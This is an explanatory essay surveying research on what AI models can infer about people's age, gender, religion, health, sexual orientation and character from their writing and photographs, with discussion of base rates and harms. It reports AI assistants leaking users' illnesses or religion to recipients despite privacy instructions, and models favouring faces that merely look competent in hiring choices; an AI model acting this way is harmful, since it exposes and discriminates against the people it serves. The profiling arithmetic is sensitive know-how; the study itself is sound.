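The best-known accuracy figure for language models, 85%, comes from Staab and colleagues. They sampled 520 public Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments, written between 2012 and early 2016 in 381 communities where people were likely to mention personal details. The researchers read every profile and recorded whatever they could work out about the eight traits the models would have to guess, including age, sex, income and location. They also rated their certainty and how hard each trait had been to find. The labelling took about 112 hours.

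Nine models then made up to three guesses about each trait. GPT-4 did best, matching the human label with its first guess 85.5% of the time and with one of its three guesses 95.2% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 98% for sex and 93% for place of birth to 68% for education and 63% for income. Larger models did better, with the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 scoring 51% and the largest 66%. GPT-4 had less information than the researchers, who could see which community each comment came from and could search the web for the harder cases. At the speed the paper estimates for models, 112 hours of labelling would take about half an hour.

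GPT-4's 85% accuracy covers only the traits that the researchers could work out with reasonable certainty, which were 1,066 of a possible 4,160 (eight traits for each of 520 people). The other three quarters had no labels to check guesses against, so the figure does not measure how often GPT-4 would have been wrong about people who had given little away. About a quarter of the original labels were also at the easiest of five difficulty levels, where the comments tended to state the fact directly. The harder cases are better evidence of inference. For five of the traits, GPT-4 still matched 69% of the labels at the hardest level, although that level had very few labels.

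None of the eight traits in this early result is special category data, which Article 9 of the GDPR protects more strongly than other personal data. However, discrimination law protects age and sex, and a place of birth can suggest an ethnic origin. The result is good evidence that a model can infer a stranger's city, but much weaker evidence that it can infer their religion.

### A thousand chatbot histories

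People write to chatbots more privately and at greater length than they do on Reddit, where they know strangers will read their comments. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and analysed 1,057 of them. Each volunteer also reported their age, gender and country, so the researchers could check guesses about these attributes.

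The researchers wanted to know what a model could still infer after the data had been cleaned. They used Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, to discard every message in which a user stated a trait outright, such as being 25 or a single mother. The same model then guessed each user's age bracket, gender and country from the remaining messages. The paper's introduction also describes removing the names of places and organisations, but its account of the method uses that step only for counting disclosures, so some local names may have remained. The model made its guesses twenty times for each person, using the earliest 5% of the history, then the earliest 10%, and so on up to the whole.

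| Share of the history | Country correct | Gender correct | Age bracket correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always give the most common answer) | 43% | 66% | 40% |
| 5% | 59% | 73% | 43% |
| 10% | 68% | 74% | 46% |
| 25% | 75% | 75% | 49% |
| 50% | 78% | 76% | 52% |
| 100% | 81% | 76% | 52% |

Accuracy rises with the amount of text, but mostly for country. For gender, the model had nearly reached its final accuracy after the first twentieth of the messages, which was dozens of messages for the average donor. Accuracy on age improved slowly and never got far above the baseline. A conventional classifier trained on word counts and writing style came close to the language model on age (a weighted F1 of 0.48 against 0.51) but was far behind on country (0.52 against 0.86). More text sometimes reduced accuracy. The model placed 94% of the Brazilians correctly after a quarter of the history, but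 only 81% after all of it.

The model mistook 165 of the 360 women for men, but only 56 of the 697 men for women. It did not recognize any of the 59 people aged 45 or over as being that old. It guessed 113 times that a donor lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, where none of them did. Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations and found that it treated technical questions as a sign of a man or a Westerner, fluent English as a sign of an American, and an interest in modern software as a sign of youth. A model's explanation does not always reliably show how it reached an answer, but these explanations fit the errors.

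The model missed half of the women in the dataset, so it would be a poor way to find them all. But when it labeled a user a woman, it was right 76% of the time, in a group that was 34% female, which makes the label useful to an advertiser.

Zaman and Garimella repeated the test on other platforms with 212 of the Indian donors, who also shared their Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube viewing histories. These donors had answered further questions about their religion, income, education and 2024 vote. They had also reported their caste, but the researchers decided on ethical grounds not to have the model guess it. The chatbot histories gave the best predictions of age, education and vote, while searches gave the best predictions of gender, religion and income. Viewing histories were generally the least informative.

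The result for religion is the most relevant here, but it is hard to interpret because the researchers give no baseline. The weighted F1 was 0.71 from chatbot histories and 0.83 from YouTube searches. If the 212 donors resembled India as a whole, where about 80% of people are Hindu, a program that always answered "Hindu" would also have scored about 0.71. The YouTube searches probably did allow better predictions than that, though much of the result came from searches for prayers and rituals, such as how to perform Muslim prayers, which come close to stating a religion.

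### One conversation

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) gave a model much less information in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*. They used a public collection of 8,011 chatbot conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries, who had reported their own traits. Many participants were told to discuss their values or something controversial, which ought to make inference easier. Kimi K2.6, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was asked to guess seven traits from each conversation and answered for 7,481 of them. The scores below are a version of F1 that here amounts to the share of correct answers.

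| Trait | Kimi K2.6 | Always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |

The model beat the baseline on only two traits, neither of which was religion or ethnicity. To check whether smaller models might hold the information without using it, the researchers also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal numbers. The classifiers usually did better than guessing, but not by much.

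This is the strongest evidence against the claim that a chatbot can tell who its users are from an ordinary exchange. It is compatible with the study of donated histories, because most of those donors had written far more than a single conversation. The researchers also switched off Kimi's step-by-step reasoning to save computing costs, so a model that reasoned first might do better. The two studies suggest that the length of the record matters a great deal, and that a company holding months of someone's messages could infer more about them than one that sees a single question.

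Neplenbroek and colleagues ran this test partly because Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, had found that chatbots' advice varies with signs of the user's identity. For example, the chatbots recommended lower salaries to non-White job applicants. One explanation is that the models infer ethnicity and act on it. Neplenbroek and colleagues found only small differences in the advice given to different groups. Where recommended salaries differed significantly, the largest gap between groups was about $360 on average, while individual conversations could shift the figure by up to $20,000. The topic of the earlier conversation explained the differences much better than the user's traits did. Users who had been discussing a job search got lower salary recommendations than users who had been discussing luxury travel. Young people discuss job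 searches more often, so they get slightly lower recommendations without the model inferring their age.

### Variation between traits and communities

*Hidden Signals in Language*, by Anay Agarwalla and Simeon Sayer, shows how much results depend on where people are writing. They used more than a million Reddit comments by people who had stated their gender, age, country or personality type on the site. They trained simple classifiers within each community and measured the "lift", which is how far a classifier's macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each group) exceeded that of always giving the most common answer.

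Averaged over communities, gender had the highest lift (0.25), followed by being from the United States (0.25) and being under 25 (0.24). Four personality traits had lifts between 0.20 and 0.23. In an evenly split group, always giving the same answer has a macro F1 of 0.33, so a lift of 0.25 gives about 0.58. That is a real but weak signal, because tossing a coin has a macro F1 of about 0.5. Any lift below 0.17 would be worse than the coin.

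The classifiers' performance varied more between communities than between traits. In a forum for transgender men, they had a lift of 0.26 for being under 25 but only 0.02 for preferring "thinking" over "feeling", a personality trait. Among vegans the figures were 0.15 and 0.11. Introversion was hard to detect among teenagers, who wrote short posts full of slang, and easier to detect in a forum about Donald Trump, where people argued at length. A community's subject did not reliably indicate which traits could be inferred from its members' posts. Forums about feminism did not reveal gender especially well, while forums about money and basic income revealed a good deal because people described their circumstances there. Agarwalla and Sayer tested only the combinations of trait and community that had looked promising in earlier trials, so their averages overstate what the method would achieve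 on Reddit as a whole.

The effect of topic is clearer for political opinion, which Article 9 does protect. When Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o guess whether users of a debating site were Republicans or Democrats, its F1 score was 0.75 from debates about politics, 0.74 from religion, about 0.7 from science and health, and considerably lower from sport, music and fashion.

The researchers also had the model rate its confidence from 1 to 5. Guesses with the lowest rating were no better than chance, while those with the highest had an F1 above 0.8. The researchers could therefore discard most of what a person had written and keep only the revealing parts. On Reddit, using only non-political topics, guesses based on a user's comments in one community had an F1 of 0.61. Combining the most confident guesses about each person raised it to 0.80. This is probably the best direct evidence that a model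 can infer a protected trait from writing about something else. But the researchers drew their Reddit users from partisan communities and did not include independents or people with no interest in politics. A model that also had to distinguish these groups from partisans would do worse.

### Traits in an assistant's replies

In all these studies, people wrote the text themselves. An AI assistant with access to someone's email, calendar and purchases can also reveal a trait when it writes on their behalf. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having assistants answer routine messages, such as a travel coordinator's request for hotel preferences.

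Researchers invented ten people and gave an AI assistant 27 facts about each, on topics such as work, hobbies, shopping and diet. They then added three records pointing to one of ten sensitive attributes, which included type 1 diabetes, hypertension, pregnancy, Judaism, Islam and financial distress. Combining the people and attributes with ten tasks, and excluding implausible combinations such as pregnant men, produced 950 cases. A separate model played the recipient. It saw the assistant's reply but none of the stored facts, and gave up to three guesses about the sender's private traits without a list to choose from.

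A recipient might guess correctly by luck, or because of something unrelated in the reply. Huang and colleagues therefore ran every case again with the three sensitive records removed, and subtracted the result. For each case the assistant wrote five replies with the records (y₁ to y₅) and five without them (c₁ to c₅). If I is 1 when the recipient names the trait and 0 when it does not, the leakage is

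average over cases of [ max(I(y₁), …, I(y₅)) − max(I(c₁), …, I(c₅)) ]

The study counted only cases where the assistant could complete the task without using the sensitive information. It also measured direct leakage, which occurs when a reply contains the trait's name or a synonym.

| Model | Trait named, ordinary instructions | Trait inferred, ordinary instructions | Trait named, told to protect privacy | Trait inferred, told to protect privacy |
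|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

When Huang and colleagues told the assistants to share only what the recipient needed, the first three models almost never named the trait, but the recipient could still work it out in 16% to 25% of cases. The clues were considerate requests, such as a fridge for temperature-sensitive medication, a meal without added salt, or a return flight before sundown on Friday. Nobody had asked the assistants to make these arrangements, and many would have been helpful if described less precisely.

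Neither giving GPT-6.1 Sol more time to reason nor deleting the name of the condition from the stored records helped much. When the assistant was instructed to protect privacy, the recipient's first guess was right in 21.0% of cases if the records could include the diagnosis, and in 20.6% if they showed only things such as insulin supplies. The assistant had evidently inferred the illness from the supplies, then left enough in its reply for the recipient to infer it too.

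The travel coordinator in these cases may know who the user is, since the reply concerns that person's own booking. Identifying the user did no harm, and the only new information is the user's diabetes or religion. The bank's loan applicant is in the same position, and protecting anonymity would not help either the user or the applicant.

The percentages probably overstate how often a real recipient would learn something. A case counts as a leak if any of five replies reveals the trait, so a single reply would leak less often. The model playing the recipient was also told to look for private traits, unlike a real hotel clerk. Huang and colleagues chose attributes that affect what people eat, spend or request, so the results do not show that other traits would leak as easily. But the comparison between named and inferred traits is convincing, because both come from the same replies.

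### Health, religion and sexual orientation

Few studies directly test whether models can infer the traits that matter most. Mireshghallah and Li examined 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, and fewer than 8% dealt with attribute inference, leaks through AI agents or the gathering of scattered public facts.

The most detailed test of inferring health from text, *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, used 240 profiles from an American health survey. For each profile, one model played that person confiding in a chatbot, and another played the chatbot. A model that had not seen the profile then tried to infer 21 attributes from the conversation. In 234 conversations, it guessed whether the person had a mental health condition, and 95% of those guesses were right.

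The researchers compared these conversations with transcripts of real counselling sessions, which weakened the result. The guessing model found evidence of depression severity in 86% of the invented conversations but only 27% of the real ones. For mental health conditions in general, the figures were 98% and 58%. A model playing a distressed person evidently talks about symptoms far more than real patients do. The real transcripts came without verified profiles, so nobody knows how many of the guesses about them were right. Only one guess in 240 conversations concerned physical illness. Testing whether a model can detect diabetes or HIV from ordinary writing about other subjects would be much more informative.

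The two 2026 studies of chatbot users suggest that models infer religion from conversations little or no better than guessing, but do better from searches. Older work found usable signals. *Inferring Human Traits From Facebook Statuses* (2018) lists the words that best separated religious users from others, including "church", "pray" and "lord" for religious users and many swear words for the others. *U.S. Religious Landscape on Twitter* (2014) found that the accounts people followed were a more robust guide to whether they were religious than what they wrote. Whether a model can detect the religion of someone who never mentions it is still an open question.

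The evidence on sexual orientation is weakest. In the invented mental health conversations, the model guessed in 43 of the 240 and was right 93% of the time. Most American adults describe themselves as straight, so a program that always answered "straight" might have done about as well, but the study doesn't report that baseline. *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (2014) predicted orientation on a social network from what other users had disclosed about themselves, not from anyone's writing. Gay men made up about 4% of the network's users, and their orientation was hard to predict when only a tenth of users had made such disclosures. The effect of other people's disclosures was about twelve times as strong for gay men as for straight men.

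The low base rate would limit even a good text model. If 4% of a forum's members were gay men and the model had the same error rates as the cooking forum's pregnancy model, only about 27% of the people it flagged would be gay men. That would be too unreliable for many purposes, but perhaps good enough for someone who wants a list of people to harass and does not care that most of the list is wrong.

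### Problems with the benchmarks

Real profiles with verified traits are hard to obtain and risky to share. Staab and colleagues never released their Reddit data for this reason, and Wang and Feamster note that the shortage has led researchers to use invented profiles. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues describe the main collection of such profiles in *SynthPAI*. They had language models play 300 fictional people and write more than 7,800 comments, from which GPT-4 recovered the labelled traits about 78% of the time. People asked to tell the comments from real ones were right about half the time, no better than chance.

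That test shows that the comments look real, but they can still contain too many clues. A model that has to write as a 45-year-old technology executive with a high income will tend to bring up the technology industry, whereas a real executive may spend years on a forum discussing only gardening. The model that writes the comments and the model that guesses from them may also share stereotypes, having learned from similar text. Neplenbroek and colleagues point out that earlier researchers got strong results from artificial conversations. Neplenbroek's team used real conversations and got much weaker results. This criticism applies less to SynthPAI than to most artificial datasets, since GPT-4 did slightly worse on it than on the real Reddit profiles.

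Other datasets take their labels from what people say about themselves elsewhere. *SPARC* (2026), which introduces a collection of transcribed speech, describes one of more than 300,000 Reddit users, labelled by searching for phrases in which they disclosed a job, hobby, age, gender or family status. This gives researchers a large sample of real people. But someone who announces a trait in one place probably alludes to it in others, so these people may be easier for a model to classify than those who keep quiet, who have the most to lose from an inference.

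The way answers are scored can also make results misleading. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) tested its system partly on the posts of public figures. To check each inferred profile, the researchers gave GPT-4 the person's real name and asked whether the profile matched its information about them. A model that recognises a celebrity from their posts could pass such a test by recalling facts about them, which would not help it profile a stranger.

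Scores also depend on how many answers are possible. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) tested models on guessing Twitter users' occupations. Google's Gemini was right 78% of the time with broad categories and 62% with finer ones, while Llama fell from 36% to 3%. The mental health study reports that one of the model's three guesses about a person's level of distress was right 99.6% of the time, but the scale had only three levels, so three different guesses would always include the right one.

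Most of these problems make models look more capable than they are, but two make them look less capable. Averages hide the confident guesses, the ones an attacker would act on. Researchers have also mostly tested models weaker than the best available. Zaman and Garimella used an open model that anyone with suitable hardware can run, and they note that commercial models might recover more or might refuse to answer.

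## What models can infer from faces and photographs

From a photograph, a model can infer things about a person from both their body and the scene around them. If a woman on a cooking forum posts a picture of a pie with her hand holding the dish, the hand may show her skin colour and rough age. The scene may show much more, such as a recognisable street through the window or a bottle of folic acid tablets, which many women take in early pregnancy. She could move the bottle before taking the picture, but she could do little to change what her hand shows.

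Inference from a scene resembles inference from text. A model can infer a possible pregnancy from a bottle of folic acid in a photograph because it has learned what folic acid is for, and anyone who doubts the conclusion can look at the bottle. Inferring a hidden trait from a face depends instead on a correlation between appearance and that trait. Software can estimate age because the correlation is strong. For other traits, the correlation may be weak, come from something other than the face, or not exist.

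The AI Act bans inferring religion or sexual orientation from biometric data, so the ban would presumably not cover a system that inferred somebody's religion from a prayer mat in the background of a photograph.

### Sexual orientation and dating photographs

The most disputed study of a hidden trait is Wang and Kosinski's, published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* in 2018. They took 35,326 photographs from public profiles on an American dating website, used a face-recognition network to convert them to numbers, and trained a classifier on those numbers to tell gay people from straight people.

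The classifier was tested on pairs of photographs that were not in its training data, each showing one gay and one straight person of the same sex. It correctly identified the gay person in 81% of the pairs of men and 71% of the pairs of women, compared with 50% for random guessing. With five photographs of each person, accuracy rose to 91% for men and 83% for women. Accuracy on this kind of test is equivalent to AUC, so the 81% result is an AUC of 0.81.

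Wang and Kosinski thought that the classifier relied mainly on face shape. They described gay men's faces as more feminine, with narrower jaws and longer noses, and lesbians' faces as more masculine. They suggested that exposure to hormones before birth caused these differences. The Human Rights Campaign and GLAAD, two large American LGBTQ organisations, called the study "junk science".

In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell offered a more ordinary explanation. They looked at the average faces Wang and Kosinski had made by merging each group's photographs, and noticed that the average straight woman seemed to be wearing eyeshadow, the average lesbian did not, and the average gay man wore glasses. So they asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions about their appearance and habits, along with their sex and sexual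 orientation.

The survey answers matched the average faces. Lesbians wore eyeshadow much less often than straight women. Gay men and women wore glasses more often, and also more often liked how they looked in them, which suggests taste rather than eyesight. Wang and Kosinski had linked gay men's sparser beards to hormones, but in the survey men in their forties who were attracted to men had as much facial hair as other men. Among young men, straight men had more, which looks like fashion. Straight men were also 29% more likely to work outdoors, a simpler explanation for their darker skin than testosterone.

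The critics then tested how well someone could do on pairs of women without seeing a face at all.

| How to choose which of two women is a lesbian | Share of pairs right |
|---|---|
| Pick the taller | 51% |
| Pick the one who does not wear eyeshadow (toss a coin if they are the same) | 63% |
| Combine seven answers about make-up, hair, glasses and outdoor work | 70% |
| Wang and Kosinski's classifier, one photograph | 71% |

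The apparent differences in face shape could come from the camera angle. If a man holds his phone slightly below his face, his chin looks larger and his forehead smaller. The critics suggest that straight men tend to photograph themselves from below, straight women from above, and gay people of both sexes from directly in front. Face recognition software is supposed to ignore the angle, but Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand, used the output of the same network to pick out faces turned to the right with 100% accuracy in 576 test images.

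This is a strong case that grooming and camera angle could produce the result, but it does not show that they did. The people surveyed were not the people in the photographs, and the seven questions matched the classifier only for women, though the classifier scored higher for men. Wang and Kosinski replied that their classifier also worked on Facebook pictures of openly gay men. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues answered that those men had chosen their pictures too. In an earlier experiment, people picked out gay men from Facebook pictures with about 58% accuracy, but only 52% when friends had posted the pictures.

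Other teams have since replicated the study with photographs they collected themselves, according to Kosinski and Wang's *Author Note*, last updated in 2022. Leuner's *A Replication Study* (2019) confirmed that models can predict sexual orientation from pictures of faces. The other replication appeared in 2022 in the journal that had published the original. The 2018 result is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one dataset. But a second collection of pictures that people chose themselves would contain the same patterns of eyeshadow and camera angle, so a successful replication does not by itself show whether the models rely on bone structure or presentation. Photographs taken under standard conditions would be a better test. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite several studies in which people shown such photographs did no better than chance, though a classifier may detect things that people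 miss.

The source of the signal makes little difference to people whose pictures are already online, since a company can run the classifier on those pictures either way. It matters a great deal for cameras that photograph people without their cooperation. If the signal came from the shape of the skull, a passport photograph or a station camera would capture it and nobody could change it. If it comes from how people present themselves, it should be weaker in such pictures, and people could hide it. It might also be weakest for people who keep their sexual orientation secret, who have the most to lose from exposure. The classifier learned only from people who had declared their orientation on a dating site, so its accuracy on everyone else is unknown.

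### From a pair of photographs to a population

Nobody outside a laboratory has to choose between two people, exactly one of whom is gay. An operator starts with a crowd. Suppose that 500 people in a population of 10,000 are gay, and that a classifier is right about 75% of the gay people and 75% of the straight people. It flags

- 75% of the 500 gay people, or 375;
- 25% of the 9,500 straight people, or 2,375.

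The software flags 2,750 people in total, of whom 375 are gay, so its positive predictive value is 13.6%. More than six in seven of the people it flags are straight, which makes a flag close to worthless as evidence that any one of them is gay.

However, 13.6% is 2.7 times the base rate of 5%, so the labels can be useful even to someone who doesn't trust them about any particular person. An advertiser who shows something to 1,000 flagged people would reach about 136 gay people, compared with 50 in a random sample, which is a good return on an inference that costs almost nothing. A police force in a country that prosecutes gay sex could limit its investigations to just over a quarter of the population and still include three quarters of the gay people.

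A classifier that is 75% right in each group is slightly better than Wang and Kosinski's was with a single photograph. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, the share of pairs it gets right converts into an accuracy for individuals:

accuracy in each group = Φ(z / √2), where Φ(z) = share of pairs right

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the formula applies when the operator sets the cut-off so that accuracy is the same for both groups. The 81% for men becomes about 73%, and the 71% for women about 65%. Even the 91% for men with five photographs becomes about 83%, which would give a positive predictive value of about 20% in the same population.

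An operator can also raise the cut-off. If the 75% classifier flagged only 1% of straight people, then, again assuming that scores follow bell curves, it would flag 95 straight people and about 82 gay people. The operator would miss most of the gay people, but almost half of the people on its much shorter list would be gay. These figures depend on the extreme ends of the curves, where real scores often depart from theory, and on pictures as informative as those on a dating site. Still, they show why a low positive predictive value at one cut-off doesn't guarantee safety.

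### What the scene adds

In early work from 2024, Tömekçe and colleagues studied whether models could infer people's traits from the objects and surroundings in ordinary pictures with no one in them.

*Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared what multimodal large language models, which accept images as well as text, inferred from posts with and without their pictures. Li and colleagues first tried real Reddit posts with images, but the models' guesses were too erratic to score, since a model might guess five traits from one picture and thirteen from the next. So they invented more than 500 users. One language model drew up a profile of twelve traits for each user, with realistic combinations such as an income that suited the occupation. Other language models invented events in the user's life, wrote posts about them and described a suitable picture. An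 image generator then produced the picture.

Six models, including GPT-4o, Google's Gemini and a Qwen model, tried to recover the profiles. GPT-4o and a model from the Qwen family scored each answer from 0 to 100, so GPT-4o scored its own answers as well as those of the other models. The table gives the average over all six.

| Trait | Text only | Text and images |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 18.5 | 92.9 |
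| Age | 7.2 | 44.0 |
| Appearance | 4.4 | 28.5 |
| Occupation | 59.2 | 72.2 |
| Health | 35.0 | 42.9 |
| Religion | 49.1 | 53.4 |
| Location | 49.8 | 48.0 |
| Hobbies | 70.2 | 61.6 |
| Income | 0.7 | 1.5 |

The jump for sex is the most striking result, but it is partly misleading. A model that always answered "female" would score about 50, so a score of 18.5 probably means the models often gave no answer when they had only text. The useful comparison is between 50 and 92.9. No model scored above 6 on income, although GPT-4 had matched human labels for income 63% of the time in the 2023 Reddit experiment. That gap more likely comes from how the two studies asked and marked the question than from differences between the users.

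The largest gains were for sex, age and appearance, which anyone can see in a person. Guesses about traits that depend on a scene improved little or got worse. Knowing what was in the pictures did not help the models work out where a user lived, and it made their guesses about hobbies worse, perhaps because they gave too much weight to a picture of one outing and too little to what the posts said plainly. Occupation is the main exception, presumably because people appear in uniforms or at work.

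The gains were modest for health and religion, the two traits in the table that Article 9 of the GDPR protects. They are also hard to interpret, because invented pictures, like invented comments, can contain too many clues. An image generator prompted to illustrate the life of a devout Catholic may well add a crucifix that a real Catholic wouldn't have photographed.

Li and colleagues also asked twenty computer science students to profile some of the same users with the help of search engines and chatbots. The students averaged 37, while Gemini averaged 54. But the students and Gemini both got every user's sex right, and the students did better than any model on education. The models' main advantage was speed. The students took about eight hours, while Gemini took a little over three and the fastest model took less than one.

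Models may already be much better than people at working out where a photograph was taken. Li and colleagues cite a system whose location errors were in some cases 21 times smaller than people's. Location is not itself a sensitive attribute, but a picture taken outside a dialysis unit or a mosque could reveal someone's illness or religion.

### Illness in a face

Illness, unlike sexual orientation, can visibly change the body, and an experienced doctor can often tell at a glance that someone is seriously ill. Researchers at the University of Copenhagen have trained a model to do something similar, using photographs that emergency staff at Herlev Hospital took to avoid mixing up patients.

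Indra Heckenbach and colleagues developed a model using pictures of more than 27,000 patients whose later survival they knew. According to *Face-gazing AI outperforms standard means of predicting mortality* (Pearson, 2026), the model predicted deaths within 3 and 30 days better than standard scores based on vital signs, blood chemistry and the urgency that staff had assigned. One of these is the early warning score, which staff calculate from breathing, pulse, blood oxygen, blood pressure and consciousness. In a Chinese report, IT之家's *丹麦最新研究* (2026), the study's senior author, Morten Scheibye-Knudsen, says the model was 34% better than that score at predicting early death.

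The most useful finding for doctors is that, among patients the staff had rated low-risk, the model picked out a group whose risk of death was more than thirteen times as high. Heckenbach suggests hospitals could monitor such patients more closely or order more tests. She and her colleagues see the face score as one input alongside vital signs and laboratory results, and want trials in which doctors use it on new patients before any hospital adopts it.

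Neither number measures how often the model is right about an individual. If one low-risk patient in 1,000 died within a month, a group with thirteen times the risk would lose 13 in 1,000. That is still a good reason for a nurse to check on everyone in the group, because a check takes little effort and missing a dying patient is terrible. A life insurer that obtained the same score could charge all 1,000 of them more, including the 987 who would survive the month.

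Age may explain some of the model's lead. Older patients are more likely to die, and age is visible in a face but is not part of the early warning score. Age is unlikely to explain all of it, though, because the model was also particularly good at recognising heart disease, chronic lung disease, diabetes and chronic kidney disease (IT之家 lists all four). Information about any of these conditions is health data under Article 9.

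At Herlev, staff photographed patients to identify them, and researchers later used the pictures to infer their health, a use nobody needed when staff took them. This is the reverse of the earlier concern that an operator might install cameras to estimate ages and later use them to recognise people. The patients wanted the hospital to know who they were, so anonymity would not have protected them as it became possible to infer more from their pictures.

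Related work in the United States uses an algorithm called FaceAge, which estimates how old a person's face looks. Researchers measured how fast cancer patients' faces aged between two courses of radiotherapy, and found that patients whose faces aged faster tended to die sooner. Harvard Gazette (2026) reports 2,276 patients, while the hospital group Mass General Brigham reports 2,279. The method needs two dated pictures of the same person, so it depends on linking one sighting to another, the ability that defenders of the identification view fear most. A hospital can already make that link, as can a social network where someone has posted a portrait every birthday for ten years.

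Both studies used patients' photographs, and pictures of healthy people in flattering light may reveal much less. However, Pearson reports that the Danish team also tested its model on Wikipedia photographs of celebrities who had since died. That suggests the model could be used outside hospitals, though age must account for much of its success in predicting when a famous person will die from an old portrait.

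### Judging character

In 2016 two computer scientists in China announced that software could recognise criminals from an identity photograph with nearly 90% accuracy. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues place their work in the tradition of physiognomy, the old belief that a face reveals its owner's character. Psychologists have found that people judge character from faces within moments and largely agree with one another, but that these judgements have little or no basis in fact.

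General chatbots also form impressions of character from faces. Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026), in *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, gave four models nearly 8,000 choices between pairs of faces. The faces came from earlier research, some of it by Todorov's laboratory. Researchers there had asked people to rate faces, identified the features that made a face seem trustworthy or competent, and altered computer-generated faces to strengthen or weaken those features. Each pair showed two versions of one face that differed by 2, 4 or 6 standard deviations on the trait being judged.

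GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged the competent-looking version of a face to be the more competent person in 87.8% of trials, and the trustworthy-looking version to be the more trustworthy in 72.7%. Lehr and colleagues then asked it which of two people was more likely to be a serial killer, be arrested for human trafficking or run a Ponzi scheme. It chose the less trustworthy-looking person in 68.7% of trials. The rate was 91.1% for the pairs that differed most, and no higher than chance for those that differed least.

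They also asked whom to hire as a university president, whose startup to fund and who should manage a retirement portfolio. They tested three newer models on these questions as well.

| Model | Judged the competent-looking face more competent | Chose it for the job or the money | Chose it when the faces differed least |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 75.2% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | 94.3% | 97.0% | 91.1% |
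| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 95.7% | 87.0% | 76.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.0% | 89.4% | 69.5% |

When recommending people for jobs, GPT-4o ignored small differences in how competent their faces looked. GPT-5, a more capable model, chose the more competent-looking face in nine cases out of ten, even though these differences meant nothing. Lehr and colleagues estimate that people given the same task would choose that face about 63% of the time, although they warn that the comparison is only approximate.

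The experiments pushed the models to choose. Each question showed only two faces, the instructions told the model to go with its instincts when unsure, and Lehr and colleagues dropped crimes that GPT-4o refused to discuss in a pilot. An employer would also have the candidates' CVs, which might well outweigh their faces. So the percentages don't predict how often a chatbot would reject an applicant over her looks. But the experiments show that a model can read character into a face and act on it, and that safety training has not stopped this, even though the same models are careful about explicit stereotypes of race and sex.

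This error is worse in a model than in people because the model makes it consistently. A candidate whose face puts off one recruiter may appeal to the next, but if many employers used the same model to compare video interviews, it would mark down the same faces for all of them.

### When the guess is wrong

No answer about those faces could have been true, because the people did not exist, but a real applicant with the less competent-looking face would still have lost the job. As on the cooking forum, false inferences can injure people as badly as true ones. If the police in a hostile country questioned all 2,750 people flagged by the 75% classifier, they would question 2,375 straight people, more than six times the number correctly flagged.

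A good reply is that this shows something about discrimination and not about privacy, since nobody learns anything about a straight man by wrongly calling him gay. As a classifier makes more mistakes, the privacy claim gets weaker, but the discrimination claim gets stronger because an employer who acts on a baseless label cannot even argue that it was relevant. On this reply, people who treat the inferred trait as the harm are combining two different complaints.

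The two complaints call for different remedies, because a more accurate classifier wrongly flags fewer people but exposes more of those who have the trait. If the operator improved its classifier from 75% to 90% accuracy in each group, it would wrongly flag 950 straight people instead of 2,375, but it would correctly flag 450 gay people instead of 375.

But the two complaints are hard to separate in practice. Neither the people on the list nor an official investigating them can tell from it which labels are correct. A man wrongly labelled gay can correct the label only by discussing his private life with the people who labelled him, so a false inference can also force him to disclose private information.

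Discrimination law would not always cover cases that privacy protections miss. It protects people on particular grounds, such as ethnicity, sex and religion, and looking incompetent is not one of them. The nearest ground might be sex, since Lehr and colleagues note that faces people rate as more competent also look more masculine. A woman who lost a job because a model rated her face as less competent would have to show that it preferred masculine features, even though she had seen only the rejection.

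## Who is harmed when nobody is named

Inferring a sensitive trait can harm people even if nobody learns their names. An organisation may treat them worse than others, or sort them in public without telling them. A state may use the trait to pick out members of a group it wants to control. Relatives may learn the trait and act on it, and people who expect strangers to draw conclusions about them may stop saying what they think. Adding a name would make the harm worse in some of the documented cases, but in others it would change nothing or might help the victim, which suggests that identification is not always the more serious act.

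### Housing adverts on Facebook

In October 2016, reporters from the news organisation ProPublica bought a housing advert on Facebook that excluded people with an "ethnic affinity" for African Americans, Asian Americans or Hispanic people. Facebook approved it within fifteen minutes. The company assigned affinities based on the pages and posts users had engaged with, without asking their race, and it argued that an affinity was not the same as an ethnicity. A landlord could exclude many Black house-hunters this way without learning who any of them were.

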